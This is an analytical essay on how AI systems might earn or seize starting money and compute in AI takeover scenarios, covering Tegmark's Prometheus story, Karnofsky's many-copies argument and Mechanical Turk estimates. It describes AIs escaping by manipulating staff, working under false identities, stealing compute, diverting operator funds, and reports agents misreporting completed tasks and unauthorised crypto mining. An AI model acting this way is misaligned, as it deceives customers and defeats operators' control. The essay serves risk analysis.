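# Honest paid work by AI copies as starting capital in arguments about AI takeover

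## What counts as honest starting capital

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems, or a small group of people using them, gain control that the rest of humanity cannot take back. Discussion of it tends to focus on the end, when machines command weapons or governments, but some accounts also describe the AI earning its first money by working. In these accounts, copies of a model transcribe recordings, write software or run a business, and the proceeds pay for computers on which more copies can work.

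The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story of this kind, which the magazine Nautilus printed as *The Last Invention of Man*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned the idea into an argument in his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Both the story and the argument require starting capital, meaning the first money or computing power that lets an AI, or the people behind it, acquire more money and computing power.

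### Why a takeover argument needs a first dollar

A takeover argument has to show that some AI would try to gain power, or that people would use it to do so, and also that the attempt could succeed. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, separates these two parts in the best-known version of the argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Two of the map's premises concern goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, a very capable system could have almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different goals give a system reason to want the same means, including resources. A separate premise, about ability, is that the AI has the means to bring any resources on earth under its control. Starting capital belongs under this premise, because an AI that wants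 resources still needs a way to get them.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worries that nearly all humans could permanently lose power to one or more AI systems. But he warns that going from seeking power to getting and keeping it is not trivial. In one of his examples, a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the AI down. He lists several ways an AI could get funds, including stealing, investing, selling products and services, and gaining influence over wealthy people or firms. He adds that the amount it could get depends on its starting position, its capabilities, and the constraints and competition it faces.

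The economist Joshua Gans formalized the same difficulty in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He used a "jungle" model, in which an agent can take everything that less powerful agents hold. The AI has power *s*, and *c* is the cost of acquiring it. At the moment of creation *s* = 0, so the AI cannot take anything from anyone. The process can begin only if the first step is free, *c*(0) = 0. In that case, the AI can take from the weakest human at no cost and use the proceeds to build the power to take from stronger ones. Gans notes that philosophers usually explain the first step by the AI's ability to persuade humans or to trade services with them, which is paid work.

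### Training a model, and running it

An AI would mainly spend early money on computing power, or compute, which lets it run more copies of itself. The difference between training a model and running it explains why copies are so cheap.

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers. To find those numbers, the developer trains the model by having it produce outputs on an enormous number of examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to shrink the gap. Running the model means using the finished numbers to do a task. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which Microsoft spent a great deal to develop and which one person spends very little to run on a home computer. He takes this from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which assumes that training costs far more than running.

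A copy is one running instance of a trained model. Running a second copy requires only a duplicate of the model file and some hardware, with no further training. If training took *T* arithmetic operations and one copy uses *r* operations per second, the same amount of computation would run one copy for *T*/*r* seconds. Dividing by roughly 31.5 million, the number of seconds in a year, converts this to copy-years, where one copy-year is one copy running for a year. If *T* is very large compared with *r*, whoever trained the model already has the hardware to run a large workforce of copies when training ends.

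Each copy is cheap to run, but enough copies running for long enough will cost more than training did, and each needs hardware for every hour it works. A copy that has to support itself must therefore break even, meaning that its revenue covers the full cost of running it. The developer of a new model already has machines, so it can run copies for a while before they break even. An AI on its own must rent machines, steal them, or find somebody to provide them. Karnofsky points out that customers generally don't have to appear in person to rent server time.

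### Economic productivity on Bostrom's list

Earning money was on the list of routes to power well before AI systems could do much paid work. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence;
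- strategizing, for planning far ahead and getting past opponents;
- social manipulation, for escaping human control and winning support;
- hacking, for breaking out of confinement and for theft, whether of money, machines or infrastructure;
- technology research, for inventing weapons, spacecraft or ways of watching people;
- economic productivity, for earning the funds that a takeover would use up.

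Hacking and economic productivity could each bring an AI large funds, so an AI that is bad at one might use the other. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* drew roughly this conclusion, and suggested that large funds plus an ordinary human level of persuasion might be enough to get human AI researchers to help.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do combined. An AI that earns as much as a competent freelance programmer has no superpower in this sense, but it may well have starting capital. Karnofsky recaps Bostrom's list, which includes the power to generate vast wealth quickly, and then argues that AIs with roughly human abilities would be dangerous even without any of these superpowers if there were enough of them.

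Money also matters more if Benthall (2017), one of Bostrom's critics, is right. *Don't Fear the Reaper* argues against the idea that an AI could become superintelligent just by rewriting its own code. Benthall considers how far a system could improve its own ability to predict, which he takes to be part of any kind of intelligence. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently choose better starting assumptions, because whatever it learns has to come from data. Further improvement therefore requires more hardware or better data, both of which lie outside the system. Benthall concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, particularly if hardware and data get harder to acquire as the system grows. Money would be very useful to an AI that needed to acquire them. His argument weakens the case that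 an AI could gain power through self-improvement alone, but leaves the case that it could start by earning money largely unaffected.

### Three questions about the money

Calling an AI's earnings "honest" can be a claim about whether the customer gets the work, whether the customer is told the truth about the worker, or who is entitled to the money. The same earnings can pass one of these tests and fail another.

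Honest paid work requires that customers get what they paid for and that nobody deceives them about who or what did it. For the earnings to count as honest capital, the AI must also be entitled to them. An AI that does honest work for its customers but diverts the fees from the company that runs it doesn't meet this condition.

Delivery has to mean that the work has been done, whatever the worker reports. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of AI agents (systems that act through software tools as well as answering questions), found agents reporting tasks as complete when they were not. In some cases, an agent reported that it had deleted confidential information while the underlying data remained accessible. This can happen without the agent intending to cheat, but the customer still doesn't get the work they paid for.

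Honesty about who does the work is a matter of degree, because a seller can mislead by keeping quiet. *The theory and practice of AI companies*, from Blockworks, described a shop whose AI manager, Luna, hired human staff by phone and video chat. When one applicant asked why the webcam was off, Luna had to disclose that it was an AI. Luna may not have lied before then, but the applicant had evidently assumed the interviewer was human. How much silence matters depends on what the other party has reason to assume. An AI that keeps quiet on a marketplace advertising human work has already misled the buyer, while someone buying soda from a vending machine probably has no beliefs about who manages it. Real work by a worker that hides what it is or who controls it is best described as work under a false identity.

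An AI system's earnings legally belong to its operator, the person or company that runs it. Instructions to a model can make this unclear. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an AI run a small shop, the instructions began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and told the model to generate profits. These instructions gave the model a role to play but didn't entitle it to the shop's revenue.

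In a stranger case, an AI system at the Chinese company Alibaba used company servers to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation, as Currency reported in *When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto* (2026), drawing on a paper by an Alibaba research team. Mining is real computation, and a cryptocurrency network rewards it by rule, whoever the miner is. The system did the work it was rewarded for and didn't deceive the network, but it was wrong to use machines that belonged to somebody else.

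### The questions applied

The first case is a developer that openly hires out its model. A customer pays the developer for a translation, knowing that a machine will produce it, and receives it. The transaction is entirely honest, but that doesn't make it harmless, because the honesty of a payment doesn't show what the money will be used for. Carlsmith observes that an AI's main route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means such as providing valuable goods and services.

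Now suppose the customer gets the same translation from an invented freelancer with a made-up name and photograph. Tegmark's characters use false identities like this for crowdwork, small online tasks paid by the piece. The translation may be just as good, and many customers wouldn't mind, but it is still work under a false identity. Sometimes the lie also spoils the product. A psychologist who pays for the opinions of a hundred people and gets a hundred answers from one model has not received what she paid for.

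Trading profits don't come from a customer. Traders on a stock exchange don't usually know, or expect to know, who is on the other side of a trade, so the duty to be truthful applies instead to dealings with the broker, who does want to know whose account it is. If an investment fund has a model trade the fund's own money within the rules, the profit is honest capital, although hardly anyone would call it paid work. The same trades would yield dishonest capital if an AI had opened the account in the name of a person who doesn't exist. Trading also requires money to begin with, so it is a better way to increase starting capital than to acquire it.

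Money an AI gets by invoicing for work nobody ordered is not honest starting capital, even if the AI identifies itself and did the work well. The recipient never agreed to pay, so the AI gets paid only if someone in the accounts department makes a mistake. This income should be grouped with theft, although it looks like earnings in a ledger.

### Three arrangements

The phrase "an AI earns money" covers three quite different situations, and evidence about one of them often tells us little about the others.

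**Humans secretly selling an AI's work.** People control the AI and hide it from their customers. Tegmark's story is the main example. The AI does real work, but it is sold under false identities. The danger comes at least as much from the people as from the AI, so the definition of takeover has to include small groups using AI.

**AIs working openly for their owners.** This is ordinary commerce, and the only one of the three cases that is honest by design. By August 2025 the start-up Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025*, AI agents made all the business decisions, including stock, prices and suppliers, while humans could restock the machines for a fee. The founders reasoned that an AI that learns to make money will know how to marshal resources to take over the real economy, as PYMNTS reported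 in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. Their machines can show whether an AI is able to run a business, but not whether it could do so while hiding from its owners.

**An AI working under cover outside human control** has no operator to direct it or collect its pay, so it poses as a person or a firm, or works through a human ally who knowingly or unknowingly holds property, signs contracts or acts for it. In principle it could say what it is and offer honest translations, but that would reveal its escape. Its work may be excellent, but it deceives the customer about who controls the worker and keeps money to which it has no recognised claim.

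Other takeover stories begin with theft, but they are not always clearly separate from stories of earning. The lone AI in the appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* steals its first computing power by hacking into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, and only then recruits allies and starts earning money. Karnofsky also describes AIs that move from open employment to covert work without leaving the company that runs them. They appear to be hard at work for the company while using its servers for their own ends and sending money to outside bank accounts.

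## Tegmark's Omega Team: from crowdwork to a media company

The story in Nautilus is about people who secretly sell an AI's work. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, places it at the fastest and most dramatic end of what might happen, and doesn't claim it is likely. He tells it in detail because he thinks that unless we can show such an outcome is extremely unlikely, we should understand it well enough to take precautions. He also gives enough figures for a reader to check the story's finances.

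### The first weekend

The Omega Team is a research group inside a larger technology company. Most of their colleagues think they are dreamers, decades away from building a general AI. The team encourages this impression because they are very close to building one. Their system, Prometheus, is still far worse than people at many things, including social skills, but they have made it unusually good at programming AI systems so that it can improve itself.

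The Omega Team starts Prometheus at nine o'clock on a Friday morning, having told their families they are on a company retreat. Prometheus is slightly worse than the team at designing AI systems but works far faster, and it finishes its first redesign of itself within an hour. By nightfall the team is ready for the second phase of the plan, making money.

The team begins with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers posted small tasks, such as transcribing a recording or sorting images, for anonymous workers. The tenth version of Prometheus can do about half of the categories of task acceptably well. For each category, it writes a small program that does only that kind of task, and the team runs many copies of the program on computers rented from Amazon's cloud division. Every dollar spent on rent earns more than two dollars. Customers typically pay after about eight hours, and the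 team immediately spends the money on more computers, so its money doubles every eight hours.

Earnings stop growing at about $1 million a day. By then the team has begun to exhaust the supply of tasks and can't earn more without attracting attention. On Sunday night they watch Prometheus's first film, which cost most of that day's $1 million to make.

### What the doubling implies

The growth rates in the story are consistent. At 9 percent an hour, money roughly doubles in eight hours (1.09^8 ≈ 1.99) and grows by a factor of about 7.9 in a day (1.09^24 ≈ 7.9), close to the eightfold growth the team reports.

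How fast the team's money grows depends as much on how quickly customers pay as on the AI. If the AI earns two dollars for every dollar spent on computing, the team's money doubles once per payment cycle, however fast the AI works. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) mention a standard policy that gave customers up to 30 days to approve or reject finished work. If every customer had taken the full 30 days, the team's money would have doubled once a month at the same profit margin.

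Tegmark never gives the opening stake, but the timetable limits what it could be. If the team started with $1,000 at eight on Friday evening, it would need ten doublings, or 80 hours, to reach $1 million. That would be four on Tuesday morning, too late for Sunday's film. Only six doublings would fit by eight on Sunday evening. A stake of *S* would grow to 8*S* by Saturday evening and 64*S* by Sunday evening, so the team would earn 56*S* in between. For that to be $1 million, *S* must be about $18,000.

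The stake must have been larger if the team had already levelled off at $1 million a day by midnight on Saturday. The team would have had only three doublings to reach the roughly $333,000 it needed to invest in each eight-hour round, which implies a stake of about $42,000.

Either sum is small for a company with its own custom-built computer cluster. The team had also spent months creating worker accounts and shell companies (firms set up to hide who owns something). So the Omegas don't start from nothing, and they could probably have found $1 million another way. Crowdwork gives them money that they don't have to request from the company's chief financial officer.

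### How much money was in Mechanical Turk

The ceiling of $1 million a day is easier to test because researchers were studying Mechanical Turk around the time Tegmark was writing. Its daily wage bill is the number of people working at any moment, multiplied by 24 hours and by their average hourly pay.

In *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018), Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis estimated how many people work on the platform. From March 2015 to July 2017, they posted a short survey every 15 minutes and paid five cents to the one worker who completed it. No worker could take part more than once in 30 days. They used a method that ecologists use to count animals. If you catch and mark *n*₁ animals, release them, and later catch *n*₂ animals of which *m* carry marks, the population is about *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered the survey, and in June 2,828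 did, of whom 593 had also answered in April, which gives a population of about 13,400.

That figure is much too low, because the method assumes that every worker is equally likely to answer. A few very active workers appear repeatedly in the samples, which makes *m* too large. When Difallah and colleagues allowed for this, they estimated about 178,800 workers over the whole period, with about 2,450 available at any given time.

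The best source on pay is Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017). *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* covers 3.8 million tasks logged by 2,676 workers who had installed a browser plugin between 2014 and 2017. It gives several hourly rates, because the result depends on whose average one takes and how one counts unpaid time, such as time spent looking for tasks. If 2,450 people are working at any given time, they work a total of 58,800 hours a day, which gives the following wage bills.

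| Hourly rate | What it measures | Daily wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| About $2 | The median worker | $118,000 |
| $3.13 to $3.48 | The mean across workers | $184,000 to $205,000 |
| $6.19 | The mean across blocks of work, ignoring unpaid gaps between them | $364,000 |
| $11.58 | The mean across customers | $681,000 |

Even the highest of these figures is below $1 million, and it is surely an overestimate, since Hara and colleagues found that the lowest-paying customers posted much more of the work. The mean rate across workers is the most suitable for this purpose, and it implies that the whole market was worth about $200,000 a day. Prometheus could do the tasks in only about half of the categories. If those categories made up half of the spending, the Omegas could have earned about $100,000 a day by taking every task in them.

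The 2,450 is the weakest number in this calculation. Difallah and colleagues got it by multiplying the total number of workers by the average worker's chance of appearing in a 30-day sample. But the survey had only 96 places a day, so no more than about 2,880 people could have appeared in 30 days, however many were working. The figure may therefore reflect how often the researchers posted their survey more than how many people were at work. If the true number was five times higher, the market could have paid $1 million a day after all.

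We can make a second estimate without it. The workers in the study by Hara and colleagues earned an average of $95.96 each and used the plugin for an average of 69.6 days, or about $1.38 a day. Difallah and colleagues concluded that the site had at least 100,000 to 200,000 workers, which gives a total of $138,000 to $276,000 a day. People who install a plugin to track their pay are probably more active than most, which would inflate this estimate. But it is consistent with the first one, and together they suggest that Tegmark's ceiling is several times too high.

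This doesn't make the plot much less plausible. At $100,000 a day, the first film costs the team ten days of income instead of one, so the plan takes longer.

A lower ceiling fits the rest of the story better. The Omegas have "thousands" of accounts. If they spread $1 million a day over 5,000 accounts, each would have to earn $200 a day, which would take a person 100 hours at the median wage. To keep each account to a believable eight-hour day, they would need more than 60,000 accounts, equal to about a third of the site's workers. At $100,000 a day, they would need only about 6,000. Difallah and colleagues found that tens of thousands of new workers joined every year, so several thousand extra over a few months might not have stood out.

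The Omega Team could have found it harder to get the accounts than to hide them. By 2026, Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* had sections on tax information and identity verification for workers inside and outside the United States, so the team would probably have needed documents for each invented worker.

Nobody can try the plan now, because Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. It had stopped accepting new customers on July 30, which SiliconANGLE (2026) took as a sign that the service would soon close. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon gave no specific reason, but that AI systems had been taking over some of the simple data tasks the site once needed people for. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* includes a different explanation from Krista Pawloski,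 an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon. She said the site had been in decline for years because Amazon put less into improving it and many workers left for its rivals.

Whatever the reason for the site's closure, workers had already begun to automate their own tasks. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, in which 46 percent of the workers surveyed had used AI for their tasks. If these workers didn't tell their customers, they were passing off AI work as human work, as the Omegas do on a larger scale.

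### Why the team makes films

Once the Omegas have reached the limit of Mechanical Turk, they look for another investment and first consider the stock market. But new rules on derivatives, introduced after a crash the year before, limit what they can do there. They also expect that they would easily beat other investors but make far less than they could by selling their own products.

Computer games look much better. The 2011 game *Skyrim* took in more than $400 million in its first week. The team is confident that Prometheus could make something equally addictive in 24 hours, using $1 million of rented computing. If that game earned $250 million in a week, the team would have doubled its money about eight times in eight days (2^8 = 256). This growth of about 3 percent an hour is slower than with crowdwork, but the team could sustain it for longer because the games market is so large. With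 a series of games, they expect to reach $10 billion before long.

A security specialist on the team talks them out of it. They don't know what goals Prometheus will develop as it improves itself, so they have kept it off the internet. Any complicated program it writes might contain something that helps it escape.

The crowdwork programs are safe enough because the team can run them inside a simulated computer, which it calls Pandora's Box, with no internet connection. For a transcription task, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The box then erases its memory and reinstalls the program, so nothing carries over to the next file. The team can't isolate a game this way, because a game needs full access to the player's machine. A curious player might also take the game apart and find the box. The same worry rules out nearly all other commercial software, a market worth hundreds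 of billions of dollars.

So the team chooses its businesses more out of fear of the AI than for profit. Crowdwork tasks have simple inputs and outputs, which makes them suitable for an AI that its owners don't trust. Films are also acceptable because the team can watch and understand them, whereas it can't understand a large program.

The team starts with animation so nobody will ask who the actors are. Its website opens the following Friday with three series of three episodes each. The first episode of each series is free, and the others cost 49 cents. Within a month, revenue reaches $10 million a day. After two months the company has overtaken Netflix, and after three it is making more than $100 million a day.

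At 49 cents an episode, these revenues amount to about 20 million sales a day after one month and 200 million after three. Revenue rises tenfold in those two months, doubling about every 18 days, compared with every eight hours on the first weekend. That still seems very fast for a business that depends on how quickly people hear about a website and how much free time they have, neither of which Prometheus can change by working faster.

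### From films to world government

The crowdwork income matters for only about a week. It can't total more than a few million dollars between the first Sunday and the opening of the website, and the film company soon earns more than that every day.

The team spends part of the new money on computers. Renting too many would raise questions, so it has shell companies build large data centres around the world. The people who run them believe they work for an ordinary cloud business. The team also hires scientists and engineers in several places and gives them research reports written by Prometheus, telling each group that the reports come from colleagues at another site. Within two years they are making better computer hardware than anyone else. The team keeps the hardware secret and uses it only to upgrade Prometheus.

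The Omegas sell other inventions through companies that appear unrelated, and lawyers hide the Omegas' control of them. A South Korean firm sells a battery that holds twice as much energy in half the mass, and a Finnish firm sells a cheap solar panel that is twice as efficient as its best competitor. The companies displace a great many workers, but they spend much of their profit hiring people for community projects, often the ones they displaced. They also donate generously to local politicians.

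Within a year of the launch, the team has opened free news channels around the world, which carry no advertisements and lose money on purpose. Until about two years after the launch, the team uses them to win trust through good reporting. Competitors can't make a profit against a rich rival that gives its product away, and many sell their channels to buyers that the Omegas secretly control. The team then uses its channels for persuasion, calming conflicts between countries and building support for a programme that includes tax cuts, smaller armies and open borders, all of which weaken governments. Parties that adopt the programme win landslide victories with candidates whom Prometheus has selected. A charitable alliance of the Omegas' companies gradually takes over the work of governments, until a single power runs the world.

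In Tegmark's story, money buys so much loyalty because the poorest half of humanity had been earning only about 4 percent of the world's income. The companies could therefore greatly improve the lives of half the world's voters with a modest share of their profits.

From the film company onwards, the Omegas succeed because Prometheus is better than any person at nearly everything. With money alone, a company could build data centres and run newspapers at a loss, but it couldn't invent a superconducting wire, make the most popular programmes in every major language or choose the winning candidate in country after country. The story therefore gives much more support to the claim that a superhuman AI could easily get its first few million dollars than to the claim that a few million dollars would lead to control of the world.

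### Real work under false names

The crowdwork is real work done under false identities. Customers get good transcriptions, but these are credited to people who don't exist. The team also deceives Amazon. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, anyone who registered entered into a binding agreement and made a declaration about themselves, which an imaginary person can't do.

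The films are more honest as products, because viewers get the episode they paid for and nobody thinks a cartoon character is a real actor. But the company lies about who made them. It claims to buy its films from small producers in places such as Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk, where it hires a few office staff who tell visitors that the production team is somewhere else. When people start to suspect that an advanced AI is behind the films, the team runs a disinformation campaign and hires real screenwriters to make the cover story more convincing.

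The deception gets worse as the business grows. The news channels credit members of the public with stories that Prometheus found by monitoring the internet. Where governments censor the press, Prometheus advises the team on whom to bribe and how. The Omegas eventually remove the last dictators through coups and uprisings. They paid for all of this with work that was honest except about who did it.

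It is also unclear whether the Omegas are entitled to the money. They are employees using their employer's computers. The chief executive is in on the plan, but most of the company knows nothing about it, and the media business has no public connection to the team. If the company operates Prometheus, then what Prometheus earns belongs to the company. Tegmark doesn't say who the shareholders are, but unless they agreed to the plan, the team is spending the shareholders' money on its own project.

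Prometheus has no money. It can only send messages and documents to a computer that the team controls, while people open the accounts, buy the advertisements and hire the staff. Still, within its first week it gives them a detailed plan for growing the business, and they come to treat it as an oracle. They could refuse its advice on spending, but in the story they generally follow it.

### Prometheus without the Omegas

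In chapter 4 of the book, Tegmark looks for weak points in the story. One is that governments might notice, since he thinks it would be hard to hide such a large project from state surveillance even today. He imagines armed agents raiding the building and taking Prometheus for themselves. Another weak point is that the Omegas make so much money only because nobody else has the technology.

His main criticism is that Prometheus would very probably escape. Even if its goal were to help humanity, it could do so faster without the team in the way. As an example, he points out that the team was doubling its wealth every eight hours on Mechanical Turk, but then slowed everything down to stay in control, and the takeover took years.

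Tegmark then suggests several ways Prometheus could escape. In one, it imitates the dead wife of a junior team member until he connects her old laptop to its terminal. In another, it hides a puzzle in one of its films. A viewer named Fred solves the puzzle and runs the program he finds, which lets Prometheus out through his computer. Prometheus rewards him with more than $10,000 in bitcoin, which it mined on hacked computers, and keeps him quiet with further prizes. Fred becomes its ally without knowing whom he is helping or where the money comes from.

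Once free, Prometheus has no money, no helpers and no computer of its own, so it runs on hacked machines. Tegmark writes that it could easily get starting capital by hacking credit cards but doesn't have to steal, because it can "earn an honest living on MTurk right away". After a day it has made its first million dollars and moves to a rented cloud-computing facility. It then sells the computer games that the Omegas were afraid to make, which bring in $250 million in the first week. The games secretly use 20 percent of the players' processing power for Prometheus's own calculations.

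Prometheus may do good work for its customers, but earning money this way isn't honest, because it uses stolen computers and presumably invented names.

The theft also lets Prometheus start with no money. Money that doubles every eight hours grows eightfold in a day, so an AI that paid for its computers would need $125,000 to have $1 million a day later. Prometheus doesn't pay for its computers, so everything it earns is profit. Gans's model requires a free first step, and Prometheus gets it by hacking. Prometheus earns its money with stolen computing power, so Chapter 4 is not really an example of an AI that earns its starting capital instead of stealing it.

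The first million is also too large. If the estimates above are right, it is several times the total that Mechanical Turk's customers paid workers in a day.

### Impett's objections

Reviewing the book in the New Left Review, Impett questions whether a system like Prometheus could exist at all. He thinks Tegmark treats the laws of physics as the only limit on what an AI can do and ignores the practical difficulties of building one. In particular, he thinks Tegmark confuses Turing's result that a universal computer can carry out any computation another computer can with the idea that an intelligence needs no body, only an internet connection. No AI researcher disputes Turing's result, but the second idea doesn't follow from it, and many would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without ever touching anything.

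Impett is right that the second idea doesn't follow from the first, but his doubt applies much less to crowdwork than to the rest of the story. Transcribing speech and labelling pictures don't require much experience of handling objects, and the Swiss survey suggests that AI was already doing a good deal of the work on Mechanical Turk by 2023. The doubt is more serious for the technology companies, where Prometheus has to discover new physical effects from stored data and predict how long engineers will need to master them, although Tegmark leaves the experiments to human engineers.

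Impett also complains that the book discusses the structure of the Milky Way more than machine learning or its role in global capitalism. Mechanical Turk is a good example. The story treats it mainly as a source of money and hardly mentions the people who lose their work to Prometheus, although half of the workers studied by Hara and colleagues made about $2 an hour or less.

The customers hardly appear either, though their reasons for buying matter to the plan. By 2018, SiliconANGLE reported, Amazon was encouraging people on the site to label data for training AI systems. An AI that can label pictures as well as a person makes many of those labels unnecessary, because customers could use the AI directly. The Omegas can sell this work only while their customers don't know that a machine can do it.

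## Karnofsky's argument from many copies

Karnofsky's AIs don't have to be as clever as Prometheus to defeat humanity if there are enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he uses "defeat" literally, to mean that everyone could end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained.

He doesn't try to explain why AIs would want this. He asks readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, humans keep building AIs that work together to overthrow them, and considers only whether the AIs could succeed. On that supposition, the argument goes like this:

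1. An AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. Training this AI takes far more computation than running it.
3. The hardware that trained it can therefore run an enormous number of copies.
4. The copies do work that earns money, which buys or rents hardware for more copies.
5. The copies coordinate against humans.
6. They obtain property where humans can't shut them down, and there they build up enough force to overpower everyone else.

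The AIs start earning at step 4, by which point they may already number in the hundreds of millions.

### Three hundred million copy-years

Karnofsky bases his figures on Cotra's biological anchors report. He assumes that an AI able to transform the world arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used in training could then run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each.

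That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6 percent of the world's 5 billion working-age people.

Both inputs differ from Cotra's central estimates. Karnofsky assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the computation she estimates, and his training run is about ten times as large as the one she expects to be possible in 2036. Her central figures for that year, 10^29 operations for training and 10^15 per second for running, would give only about 3 million copy-years. Karnofsky points out that her central assumptions would strengthen his case, because they put the AI further in the future, when it would come out of a much larger training run. But this means the population would be enormous only if the training run were also very large.

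In another way, his figure is too low. It treats computing power as a supply that the copies use up, but the machines could keep running them after the year ends. *Counting AGIs* (2024), a review of several such estimates, gives 100 days as a common length for a training run. Machines that performed 10^30 operations in 100 days could run more than a billion of Karnofsky's copies at once, for as long as somebody paid to keep the machines on.

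### Where the money comes in

In Karnofsky's main case, humans create a huge population of AIs because it is profitable. The starting capital is the hardware the developer assembled for training, which can run hundreds of millions of copies before any of them earns anything. Paid work only adds to that number. The copies develop trading strategies and new technologies, the developer spends the profits on more hardware, and the number of copies could soon reach billions. Karnofsky thinks they might end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

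None of this has to be secret, because the AIs work openly for their owner, who decides to buy the hardware. The AIs are waiting for a chance to take over, but the financial accounts would look the same if they were loyal.

Once the AIs want something of their own, they can also use money to establish a base. They might give a human ally valuable inventions and instructions for getting rich, and ask the ally to rent servers and buy property for them. They might also divert money from the company that runs them. Any base they establish can then grow as the AIs there earn money and buy more computing power.

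Karnofsky also considers a more cautious world, in which humans let human-level AI use only a tiny part of the available computing power. He thinks this could be more dangerous in many ways. Plenty of computers could run an AI, and few other AIs would be competing for them, a situation the researcher Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Karnofsky's lone AI starts out in this world. It begins with theft, by hacking into servers, and then grows mostly through what it earns.

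Karnofsky's usual example of how AIs would make money is quantitative trading, in which computers use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell. He doesn't mention freelancing. Trading suits his argument because a trader doesn't have to find customers or pass interviews, and a strategy that works with a small sum will often work with a larger one. But profitable trades run out, and a million copies of one model would probably find many of the same ones. The developer in Karnofsky's argument has money to trade with, whereas his lone AI would first have to get some from an ally, earn it some other way or steal it.

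Money helps with this only if somebody has hardware to sell. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing about 3.4-fold a year. Demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, seems to be growing about tenfold a year. One rich buyer could still expand quickly by outbidding everyone else. But at 3.4-fold a year, the world as a whole needs almost two years to increase its capacity tenfold, the increase required to go from 300 million copies to 3 billion at the same efficiency.

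### More copies without more money

The AIs could avoid some of this shortage by learning to run on less hardware. Karnofsky mentions this in the essay and discusses it further in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

If a company's AIs find a way to run each copy on half as much hardware, the company can run twice as many copies. If twice as many AI researchers can then double the efficiency again, the number of copies keeps growing without the company buying more machines. Karnofsky said he was still examining how likely this was, but thought there was at least a decent chance that it would lead to explosive progress.

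Karnofsky compared this with economic history. For most of the past, new ideas let people produce more, which supported a larger population, which had more ideas. This loop ended a couple of hundred years ago, when people stopped having more children as they got richer. AIs could restart it, since a company can turn money or better software directly into more copies.

Karnofsky expects slower progress where it depends on experiments or construction. Money matters more there because it can pay for things such as automated factories that build solar panels, and the extra energy can bring in more money. But the argument doesn't depend on paid work, because software research could increase the number of copies even if none of them sold anything.

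Karnofsky also told listeners who doubt that superintelligence would be so powerful to set it aside, because a great many AIs that merely matched the most capable humans would be worrying enough. Wiblin regretted that people had rarely made this "sheer numbers argument", and partly blamed himself.

### The sum with recent figures

No developer is known to have come close to a training run of 10^30 operations. The largest known run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. The estimate is uncertain because it relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI says are often vague. If each copy needs as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, the computing power used for a run of this size could run copies for a total of 5 × 10^12 seconds, equivalent to about 160,000 copies running for a year. That number is closer to the staff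 of one large technology company than to the population of a country. Karnofsky's figure is 2,000 times larger.

The computing power needed to run a copy is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, performs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Multiplying the two low figures together and the two high figures together gives a range of 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 operations for an hour of human work. A copy that kept pace with a person would therefore need about 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second. Karnofsky's 10^14 is near the top of this range, and 10^13 is around the middle.

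| Training run (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky, about 2036) | 10^14 | 300 million |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 10^14 | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 10^13 | 1.6 million |
| 3.9 × 10^27 (projection for 2027) | 10^14 | 1.2 million |
| 3.9 × 10^27 (projection for 2027) | 10^13 | 12 million |

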